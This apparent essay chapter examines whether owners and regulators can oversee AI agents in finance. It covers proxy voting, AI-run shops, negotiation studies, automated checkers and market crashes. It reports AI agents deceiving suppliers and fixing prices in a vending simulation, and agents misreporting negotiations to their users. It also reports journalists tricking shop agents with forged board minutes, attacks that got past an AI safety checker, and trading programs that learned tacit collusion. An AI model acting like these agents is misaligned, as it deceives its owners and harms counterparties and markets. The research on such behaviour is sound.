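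J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), issued in April, leave named groups of people responsible for its votes, not the AI tool, although Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, wrote that the bank would "rely solely" on the platform. An administrator works with portfolio managers and analysts, and a committee of senior staff approves the rules each year and reviews difficult cases. For US companies, the staff who decide may use only research produced in-house. Outside services still process all the votes, and they decide some of them, for example where JPMorgan has a conflict of interest or where only certain index-tracking portfolios hold the shares.

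The guidelines settle who has formal authority, but real authority depends on how often a portfolio manager departs from the tool's recommendation and how much she knows when she agrees with it. If 2,000 of the 3,000 meetings fell within 60 working days in spring, she and her colleagues would have to handle more than 30 a day, most with several items to vote on. Torrenzano worries that JPMorgan has removed one set of gatekeepers and become a gatekeeper itself. The worry seems fair, although a bank that manages the money at least has a duty to the people who own it.

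The SEC director wants more such tools. He imagines an AI agent that reads hundreds of companies' documents, compares them with an investor's stated values and recommends votes almost for free. People would still have to review the results. This could give small shareholders more control, since most of them would otherwise not vote.

Companies are offering individual shareholders a different kind of automation, a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends. Exxon Mobil won approval for the first such scheme in 2025, and in September 2026 the SEC's staff cleared the way for any public company to run a version designed by Tesla. Shareholders choose whether to join, and in the version planned by the bank Goldman Sachs they can change any vote or leave. But companies need not offer a standing instruction to vote against the board, and the activist investor James McRitchie called the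 design "blatantly one-sided".

A 2025 vote at Goldman shows how much this could matter. About a third of the votes cast opposed $80 million in retention bonuses for its two top executives, and Hunter reports that holders of about a quarter of the shares did not vote. So of every 100 shares, roughly 25 opposed the bonuses, 50 supported them and 25 were not voted. If those last 25 had all followed the board, opposition would have dropped from 33% to 25% without anyone changing their mind. Shareholders made little use of the schemes in the 2026 voting season, so their effect is unknown.

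In October the SEC's staff added that a scheme may, with some conditions, let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations instead of management's. An AI adviser could presumably be that third party, so small investors could delegate without relying on the management they are supposed to supervise.

The fund company Vanguard lets investors in certain funds choose a policy for how their share of the fund's votes is cast. Vanguard (2026) reports that more than half a million people took part this year, over six times as many as before, but still only about 1% of its 50 million or so customers. They said roughly what they wanted and left the rest to someone else, without studying thousands of proposals. Most owners could do no more than that in an economy run by AI. In the model's terms, they were trying to raise α without raising E.

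### Shops run by AI

Nobody has yet tested what owners decide when AI runs an entire large company, but a few small experiments have tried it with shops. In early 2025 Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, stocked a small refrigerator with baskets on top, set the prices and talked to customers over the office messaging system. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, began by stating that it was the "owner" of the machine and had to make a profit.

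Claudius lost money. It set bad prices, selling tungsten cubes for less than they cost, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. On 1 April it insisted that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer. Some of this was incompetence, a low e. But it also gave discounts to customers who asked for them, which looks more like a low α because it served the customers at the owners' expense.

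For a second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius better tools and an AI manager, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve spending. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the business grew to three locations. But The Decoder judged that adding the manager had mixed results. Cash was a lenient supervisor, approving about eight requests for refunds or credit for every one it turned down. The better tools may have helped more than the extra layer of management.

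A version of the shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom did much worse. Joanna Stern reported there in December 2025 that journalists had persuaded Claudius to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5. After Cash was brought in to restore order, a reporter produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's powers. Both AI agents accepted the minutes, and everything was free again. The agents deferred to formal authority but could not tell who had it, so anyone able to forge a convincing document could take control.

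Andon Labs also runs a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ended with about $8,000 on average. It also misled suppliers, promised a refund that it never paid, and agreed on prices with competitors. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so its α was high if the owner wanted only money. If she also cared about honest dealing or obeying the law on price-fixing, the system served her interest in money at the expense of her other interests, and she could not have learned this from the bank balance alone.

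## Whether people can check what their AI agents do

An owner can replace an AI agent that works against her only if she notices the problem. She could approve each decision before it takes effect, judge the agent by its results, or have a second AI system check the first. So far, people have been bad at approving decisions one at a time, and a small, steady loss can take centuries to detect from results. AI checkers catch far more of the obvious mistakes than people do, but an owner can still lose a lot of money through decisions that don't individually look like mistakes.

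### Project Deal

In December 2025 Anthropic let AI agents trade its employees' belongings for a week. The 69 volunteers, all from its San Francisco office, had $100 each to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and their answers became their agents' instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without asking anyone for approval. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met to hand over the goods.

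Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once and did not tell the participants how they differed. In two copies, including the one whose deals people carried out, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Many items sold in more than one copy, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same object. On average, Opus sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are large given the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and for $38 with Haiku.

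The participants hardly noticed the difference between the two models' deals. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), averaging 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If they had all chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time.

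The participants worked for the company that made the agents, the sums were small, and eight of the 69 never started the survey. Nobody lost real money through a weak agent, because every agent in the real market ran on Opus. People may also have cared more about which items they got than about a couple of dollars. But Anthropic showed them the results from all four markets, an advantage ordinary customers lack. Someone who sells a bike for $38 normally sees only that price and cannot know that another agent would have got $65.

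### Simulated markets

Researchers have found similar gaps in simulations. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Weak models selling to a strong one took in about 9.5% less than a strong seller did, while weak buyers paid only about 2% more. One small model exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases, and several models told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the list price. Agents with generous budgets also bargained less hard, so a rich user could overpay even if her agent obeyed every limit she set.

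The best newer models rarely make such serious errors. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. In 19.2% of cases, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side, while the strongest never did. But a stronger model did not always get a better deal. When the best models from different companies negotiated with each other as sellers and buyers, Alibaba's kept 27% of the gains as a seller and Google's kept 48%. In Project Deal, all the agents came from one company, which may be why the stronger model won so reliably.

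The two studies also differ on how much instructions matter. Project Deal's participants gained nothing measurable by telling their agents to bargain aggressively. Of the factors Liang and Xu varied, the patience they assigned to each agent had the largest effect on who gained.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that the side with less information in used-car negotiations got more of the gains with all five models, the opposite of what standard bargaining theory predicts. An owner therefore can't safely judge her agent's deals by how capable or well informed the agent is.

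Agents can also fail to compare offers before choosing one. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a contractor and businesses' agents made them offers. The customers' agents took the first offer 60 to 100% of the time and almost never took the third, so a business gained far more by replying quickly than by making a better offer. When the agents saw 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The best models came close to the ideal result only when the researchers gave them the best matches directly.

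A customer in such a market might get a decent meal at a normal price and be satisfied. She would never hear about the better offers her agent ignored.

### Approving each decision

People could make their agents ask for approval before acting. Anthropic does not recommend leaving people out the way Project Deal did, and approval would have prevented at least one mistake there, when an agent bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, a Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than a thousand people, found that they were cautious about letting AI act for them.

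People become less cautious with AI agents as they gain experience. The best data come from people who use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

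The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's text from the same research, reports that when other companies' software used Anthropic's models, people seemed to have some involvement in 73% of actions, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. These figures offer limited reassurance about investing, because finance accounted for no more than a few percent of this activity, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades its models ordered were real. Programmers also get clearer warnings than investors do, since a crash shows them that they need to step in, but an investor gets no such signal when an agent overpays by 2%.

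By the summer of 2026, Claude Code's users were approving 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That could be reasonable, since most requests are harmless. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was introducing an automatic alternative. Even so, 5% is very low for commands that were meant to look dangerous.

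Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on machines. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads people to follow bad advice and to miss problems that the machine did not flag. In a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Linda Skitka and her colleagues, people with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to report, while people without one missed 3%, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra work.

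People check AI advice better when they know the subject and care about the outcome. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs, whereas most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. Professional fund managers may therefore check AI advice better than the coding testers did. Ordinary savers care about their money but lack that expertise.

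People also reject good advice. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes often refused to use it, even when it had done better than the human alternative. They called this algorithm aversion. Investors often see what look like mistakes. If returns average 7% a year with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, even an excellent adviser loses money in about one year in three. An owner who approves everything in good years and fires her adviser after a bad one is mostly reacting to luck.

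In 2022, the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, he concluded that low-level approval mainly satisfies a procedure on paper and shifts the blame to whoever gave the approval.

Even an owner who reads every proposal carefully may depend on her agent's description of it. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between AI agents. In some, the agent could consult a user, played by another AI model, who could not see what the two agents said to each other. The agent misreported the negotiation to its user in about 13% of these runs. The rate was 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent urged its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller would not go lower, which the seller had never said.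 Agents that behaved badly got neither better nor worse deals on average, so users could not have spotted them from the results.

An active user still raised the payout by 13.7% on average, with most of the gain coming from simple haggling over a price. A user who gave guidance only at the start raised it by 7%, and one who answered every question with "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing.

People may be better at judging plans than single actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests, though some users who reject a plan may just have changed their minds about what they want. An investor could approve a policy on how much risk to take and how much cash to pay out each year, and leave the trades to the agent. She would move from approver to observer, in the terms of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). She would then need a way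 to tell whether the agent was following the policy.

### How long results take to reveal a loss

Suppose an AI adviser costs its client 1% a year, through hidden fees or slightly bad trades, and her returns have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which is typical for shares. Her average return over T years has a standard error of 15/√T, which measures how far luck usually moves it from the true average. By a common rule of thumb, a shortfall is convincing once it reaches two standard errors. A shortfall of 1% does so when

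2 × 15/√T = 1

so √T is 30 and T is 900 years. Even then she has only an even chance of detecting the loss, because luck is as likely to hide part of it as to exaggerate it. By that time her wealth would be about one 8,500th of what it should have been. Over a more realistic 30 years, the adviser would cost her 26% of her final wealth, and she would probably never know. Looking at her returns every day would not help, because daily returns are so much noisier relative to their average that the extra data bring no advantage.

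A better test is to compare her returns with those of an index fund that holds similar shares, since both rise and fall with the market. The test's precision then depends on how much the gap between the two returns varies. The table gives the number of years until the expected shortfall reaches two standard errors.

| Yearly loss | Her returns alone (vary by 15 points) | Gap to index varies by 5 points | Gap to index varies by 2 points |
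|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 16 |
| 3% | 100 | 11 | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 1 | 0.2 |

Large thefts therefore show up fairly soon, especially in an ordinary portfolio. A dishonest adviser could avoid detection for longer by choosing investments unlike any index, such as stakes in private companies, which have no daily market price.

Checking individual trades can reveal a problem much sooner. Suppose an agent overpays by an average of 0.05% compared with the best price available at that moment, and the difference varies by 0.5 percentage points from trade to trade. By the same calculation, the owner would need 400 trades to detect this, or 40 days if the agent makes ten a day. But the owner would also need complete records of the trades and of the prices on offer, and in practice would probably need another AI system to go through them.

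### AI systems that check other AI systems

Anthropic also gave the 1,053 dangerous commands to an AI checker, which blocked 89% of them regardless of how long the session had lasted. The human testers caught only six commands that the checker missed, so adding a person to the checker would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the AI checker contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users chose their own method, and another AI model graded the harm.

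The checker looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. Similar checks would work for some financial decisions. A simple program can block a purchase that exceeds the budget, and Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks to stop weaker models from signing contracts at a loss. Such rules would not have stopped Haiku from selling the bike for $38, because that is a plausible price for a broken bike.

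Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 11% of bad actions and their errors are unrelated, only about 1.2% get past both. But if they fail on the same cases, the second adds nothing. In Anthropic's shop experiment, the AI manager fell for the same forged board minutes as the agent it was supposed to supervise, and both ran on models from the same company.

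AI checkers may also trust their own tools too much. *Trusting the Tool* tests this on models that use a scanning program to look for security flaws in software. One remedy it tries, drawn from research on people, is to make the model commit to a judgement before it sees the program's results.

A checker that handles accidents well may do worse against an agent trying to get around it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks on Anthropic's checker, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. If an agent could try ten unrelated tricks and each had a 7% chance of working, at least one would succeed about half the time. The owner would be much safer if she shut the agent down the first time the checker caught it.

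An owner can at least measure how often a checker catches bad trades. If she plants 100 bad trades among the real proposals and the checker catches 89, she can estimate its catch rate for such trades to within about six percentage points. The test might take an afternoon, but it doesn't measure how well the checker catches kinds of bad trade she didn't think to plant.

### Benchmarks, audits and competing advisers

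Most people will rely on others to run such tests. Many benchmarks for shopping agents score only whether the agent completes its task. *PriceBench* (2026) measures which of several acceptable options a booking agent chooses, to see whether it tends to favour expensive brands, for example. It first screens out models that simply pick whichever option is listed first, because their choices reveal nothing about their preferences.

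*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes an audit that measures, in money, how much sellers can influence an agent. If a "bestseller" badge makes an agent as willing to buy a product at $110 as it would otherwise be at $100, the badge costs the user up to $10. The audit also found a strong bias towards the first option. Bansal and colleagues had reported a similar problem a year earlier.

Tests like these can miss important behaviour. Pan and colleagues found misreporting that appears only when an agent has a user to report to, so a test that gives the agent fixed instructions and scores the final deal would not detect it. An audit of one version of a model is also weak evidence about the next version.

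Owners could also give the same job to competing agents. This works well for buying a car, because a buyer can get two quotes in a day, but much less well for investing. If luck made two advisers' results differ as much as it did between runs of the same model in Wang's tests, it would take well over a century to detect a 1% difference between the advisers. If both advisers took the same hidden cut, comparing them would never reveal it.

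*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two ways to protect people who cannot tell a good agent from a bad one: credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability, and a basic agent service for everyone. Matching by ability may not make deals even, given how unequally the best models from different companies divided the gains in Liang and Xu's negotiations. A basic service looks more promising, because whoever ran it could afford checks that no single customer could. An operator with a million users could repeat the same negotiation a thousand times with different agents, as Anthropic did on a small scale when it sold the same bike in parallel markets.

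## Whether supervisors can still oversee markets run by AI

An owner whose agent works perfectly still depends on the market it trades in. If prices collapse for ten minutes while her agent is selling, or other traders' programs keep prices unfair, checking her agent will not help. Exchanges, brokers and regulators such as the SEC share the job of preventing this. They watch trading for signs of trouble, find out who is responsible, and halt trading when necessary. These methods date from when people placed the orders, at a pace other people could follow.

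### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, bad economic news from Europe had made US investors nervous, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. At 2:32 pm a large investment firm began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts. They were worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (2010) by Chilton, then a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. The firm left the sale to a program, which sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

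Trading volume can be high even when few people want to buy. Fast-trading programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, which made the selling program speed up. In one 14-second period, the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The contract's price fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

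At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover. By then the panic had spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from what the shares had been worth minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3 pm, before any supervisor had time to do anything useful.

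Explaining the crash took much longer. Schapiro and Gensler (2010), in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*, note that their staffs published preliminary findings after 12 days. The full report came out almost five months after the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but economists still disagree about how much he contributed.

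### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 it installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had later moved the part that signaled when an order was complete, and never retested the program.

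When the market opened on 1 August, the old program began filling 212 small customer orders and did not stop, making over four million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

People at Knight had several chances to stop the faulty trading. Before the market opened, the company's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the huge position building up at the opening, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits it was supposed to help enforce, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old program on those servers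 too.

Knight paid a $12 million fine, and the losses took it to the edge of bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported. A rival firm merged with it the following year. Supervision failed because the people watching could not understand what they saw quickly enough.

### Brakes that work without people

Exchanges and regulators have responded mainly by letting machines do the stopping. People set the rules in advance, and software applies them.

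| Safeguard in US share markets | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Halts trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%; closes the market at 20% | A crash in a few shares, or a decline spread over weeks |
| Price bands for single shares | Block trades too far from the recent average price, and pause trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge | Manipulation that moves prices by less than the band |
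| Kill switch | Cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones | Losses on what the firm has already bought or sold |
| Pre-trade limits | Reject orders that break limits on price, size or the firm's total exposure | Harm from many orders or firms that each stay within their limits |

The market-wide circuit breaker did not halt trading in the flash crash because it then required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%. Regulators later lowered the threshold and added the price bands. The revised breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

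A pre-trade limit would have saved Knight. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million in less than a second. The SEC had already adopted a rule requiring brokers to have automatic limits, so the problem was Knight's failure to comply with it.

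Automatic trading halts can also cause trouble. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker to close its stock market whenever prices fell 7%. The breaker closed the market on the day it took effect and again three days later, after less than half an hour of trading, probably in part because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. The authorities suspended the breaker that week.

In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, suggests studying a similar brake for AI that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. Such a brake would be easy to use while AI agents make up a small part of the market. If they came to do most of the buying, turning them off would remove most of the demand, and prices might fall further. A 15-minute halt gives people time to read the news and decide whether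 shares are cheap, but they can buy only if they still have the money and authority to do so.

### High prices without an agreement

None of these brakes would react if trading programs learned to keep prices steadily unfair. Emilio Calvano and three co-authors showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) how this could happen among sellers. They simulated two programs that repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a score for every action in every situation, tries actions at random, and raises the scores of those that lead to higher profits. The programs could see the last round's prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

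The researchers measured the result by

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N)

where π is the average profit the programs earned, π_N is the profit under ordinary competition and π_M is the profit if the two sellers acted as a single monopoly. Δ is therefore 0 for full competition and 1 for perfect collusion. It usually came out between 0.7 and 0.9.

To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own price in the next round, so the first gained little. Over the following rounds, both gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to respond to undercutting with a price war, which is how human cartels enforce their agreements. When the researchers set the programs to maximize only immediate profit, most of the effect disappeared.

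Adding competitors weakened collusion but did not end it. Δ was about 0.64 with three programs and 0.56 with four. Learning took about 850,000 rounds on average. That would take more than 2,000 years for a shop that changed its prices daily, but about a day for programs that traded ten times a second.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji applied the idea to financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). In their simulated market, several trading programs have better information than other traders about what a share is worth. When the share is too cheap, each program can profit by buying it, but their purchases push up the price and reduce the profit. They would all earn more if each bought a little less. The programs learned to hold back in two different ways, depending on how much random trading by others moved the price.

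When there was little random trading, each program treated an unusually large price move as a sign that another had probably bought too much. The programs responded by trading aggressively for a while, which punished any program that had cheated. When random trading was heavy, this could not work, because the programs could not tell cheating from noise. They still held back, because of a flaw in how they learned. A program that trades aggressively and happens to lose money gives that strategy a low score and stops trying it, so it never discovers that it was unlucky. If it happens to make money, it keeps trying the strategy and soon corrects the inflated score. If all the programs share this flaw, they all become too cautious, and they all profit.

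Both results come from simulations with simple programs, and collusion would be harder in a market full of varied, changing competitors. But there is some evidence from real markets. Stephanie Assad and her co-authors studied German petrol stations that had probably begun using pricing software. Where two or three stations competed, their profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted it.

Language models can also collude by sending each other messages, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it agreed on prices with competitors in the simulated vending business. Supervisors could at least find such messages. US antitrust law punishes agreements to fix prices, but programs that have only learned to avoid price wars may not have made one. These programs profit at the expense of whoever trades with them, including pension funds. If AI systems kept those profits, the human share of capital could shrink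 without any trade looking suspicious.

### Many investors, few models

Suppose 100 funds each have a 10% chance of selling a share after bad news. If they decide independently, about ten will sell, and the chance that more than 20 will sell is less than one in a thousand. If they all follow one model that gives them the same answer, there is a 10% chance that all 100 will sell at once. Each fund is still as likely to sell as before, so nothing in its own records would look unusual.

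More generally, if n investors make errors of typical size σ, and any two investors' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If investors' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the average error shrinks towards zero as more investors join. If ρ is 0.25, the average error never falls below half the size of one investor's error, however many join.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested how similarly language models trade. Seven models each responded to 64 scenarios that varied a share's recent gains, its volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between its price and its true value. Some agreement is useful, because a share's price moves closer to its value when all the models buy it while it is underpriced. The researchers removed this agreement and compared what was left. More capable models behaved more alike, and whether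 two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Investors might therefore get little protection from choosing different suppliers. However, seven models make only 21 pairs, and the models answered questions about scenarios instead of trading in a market that reacts.

Two copies of the same model can also act differently, as they did in Wang's stock-picking tests. In laboratory tests of herding, language models have copied other traders less than people do, relying more on their own information. But even agents that never see each other's trades will sell together if they read the same news and draw the same conclusion.

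AI systems at different firms could also fail together if they depend on the same suppliers. 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026) reports on a Bank of England survey in which about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems the firms considered most important. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the firms' arrangements for cloud services and computing power. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of the outside systems they used, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances that they were safe.

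### Who intended the trade

Laws against market abuse often depend on what a trader intended. Under US law, spoofing means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade. Cancelling the same order because the news has changed is legal. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia in the first criminal trial for spoofing. The man who wrote his trading program testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would act like a decoy. Prosecutors later tried the programmer who had built software for the trader Navinder Sarao, but dropped the case after the jury could not agree.

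AI agents could manipulate a market without any such request. Suppose a saver tells her agent to beat the market. It buys forecasts from a second agent and passes them to a third, run by another company, which discovers that placing and cancelling large orders moves prices in its favour. Because the saver wanted a good return and the companies wanted satisfied customers, an investigator might read every message in the chain without finding anyone who meant to deceive the market.

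But the law does not have to rely on intent. British and EU rules can treat an order as manipulation if it is likely to give a misleading signal, even if nobody meant it to. Knight broke the law by having inadequate controls, and the SEC did not need to show that anyone at the firm intended harm. For the violation to be "willful", the firm only had to know what it was doing, not that it was breaking a rule. Regulators could apply the same approach to any broker that connects AI agents to a market.

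That would make it easier to settle who pays for the harm than who could have prevented it. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in a 2024 speech that heads of trading will be responsible if their AI systems cause trouble. The speech was about systems that human traders may not fully understand. The threat gives managers a strong reason to test such systems or avoid them. But if competition forces every firm to use them, a manager may have to answer for decisions that no one in her position could have checked.

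### What regulators have said

The Bank of England has become more worried over the past year. In October 2025, Hall told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By June 2026, Breeden was saying that keeping a human in the loop for everything agents do was "unlikely to be realistic", and that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

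The Bank still thinks AI agents play a limited part in the most important financial functions. Only 2% of firms in its survey gave agents broad autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to carry out trades within a year. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the Bank's concern that agents could move deposits and investments so fast that banks and regulators would have less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner wanted. If a million savers' agents detected on the same evening that a bank looked weak, moving the money would be in each owner's interest, but the combined withdrawals could empty the bank by morning.

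The Bank does not yet know how such agents would behave in a crisis, so it is testing them in a simulated market. Its partners are Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language models act as portfolio managers. The researchers want to learn what makes the models trade alike and whether the models make a crisis worse. A summary of the project says that existing methods may not be able to predict what new kinds of AI will do.

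International bodies have mostly described the risks and asked for better information. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of large economies, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI. They lacked agreed definitions and comparable data, and had trouble judging which AI services were critical. In June 2026 the FSB consulted on good practices for financial firms, such as testing models and planning for failures. These practices should help to prevent another trading-software failure like Knight Capital's, but a firm that followed them all could still sell at the same time as other firms.

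IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, listed dependence on a few outside suppliers among its main concerns in a March 2025 report on AI in capital markets. *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, by the IMF's Tobias Adrian (2026), separates the question of whether AI companies' shares are overvalued from that of how AI changes the work of financial firms. A crash in AI shares could happen even if people made every trade.

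In the United States, the SEC withdrew a proposed rule in June 2025 that would have made brokers and advisers deal with conflicts of interest in their predictive software. In December 2025, FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, warned that AI agents might act without human approval or go beyond what their users had authorised. It also noted that long chains of reasoning could make the agents' actions hard to trace.

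### Separate markets for agents

Markets for AI agents could also be kept apart from the ones people depend on. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets in which agents trade with each other. A sandbox economy is impermeable if events inside it can't easily affect the human economy, and permeable if they can, in which case a flash crash could spread to everyone. The paper argues that an accidental and highly permeable agent economy is on its way unless people deliberately design something else.

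The agents might have their own currency. Human supervisors would then watch its exchange for ordinary money, which could be kept slow, instead of millions of fast trades. Suppose a bank's agents could convert no more than $10 million a day. A fault like Knight's could run for 45 minutes inside the sandbox and cost the bank at most $10 million in real money that day, unless courts made it honour the rest of its agents' debts.

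Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely sealed sandbox would be useless, since agents have to buy real things for people. As more of the economy moves inside the sandbox, its boundary protects less. No single company or government controls how permeable that boundary is. A firm whose agents trade freely could take business from one whose agents are delayed at the boundary, so separation would probably need rules that apply to everyone.

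A more modest option is to slow the market down. The economist Eric Budish and his co-authors have proposed replacing continuous trading with auctions held at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second. This would remove the reward for being a millionth of a second faster. It would also give automatic checks more time to work, though the intervals would still be too short for a person to review the trades.

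### What automation gives supervisors

Investors have gained a lot from automated markets. Until 1997 most US share prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, so someone who bought 100 shares and sold them straight away typically lost at least $12.50 to the gap between buying and selling prices. For many large companies the gap is now one cent, and the same trade costs about $1. New rules made part of this possible, but Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld found that automated trading itself narrowed the gap for large companies when the New York Stock Exchange introduced automatic price quotes in 2003. Slowing trading to human speed would mean giving up some of these savings.

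Machines also leave better records than people shouting on a trading floor did. For the flash crash, investigators had data on over 19 billion traded shares and the best prices for more than 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). Even so, prosecutors didn't charge Sarao until five years later. The data showed what each order did, but investigators still had to work out which orders mattered and why somebody had placed them.

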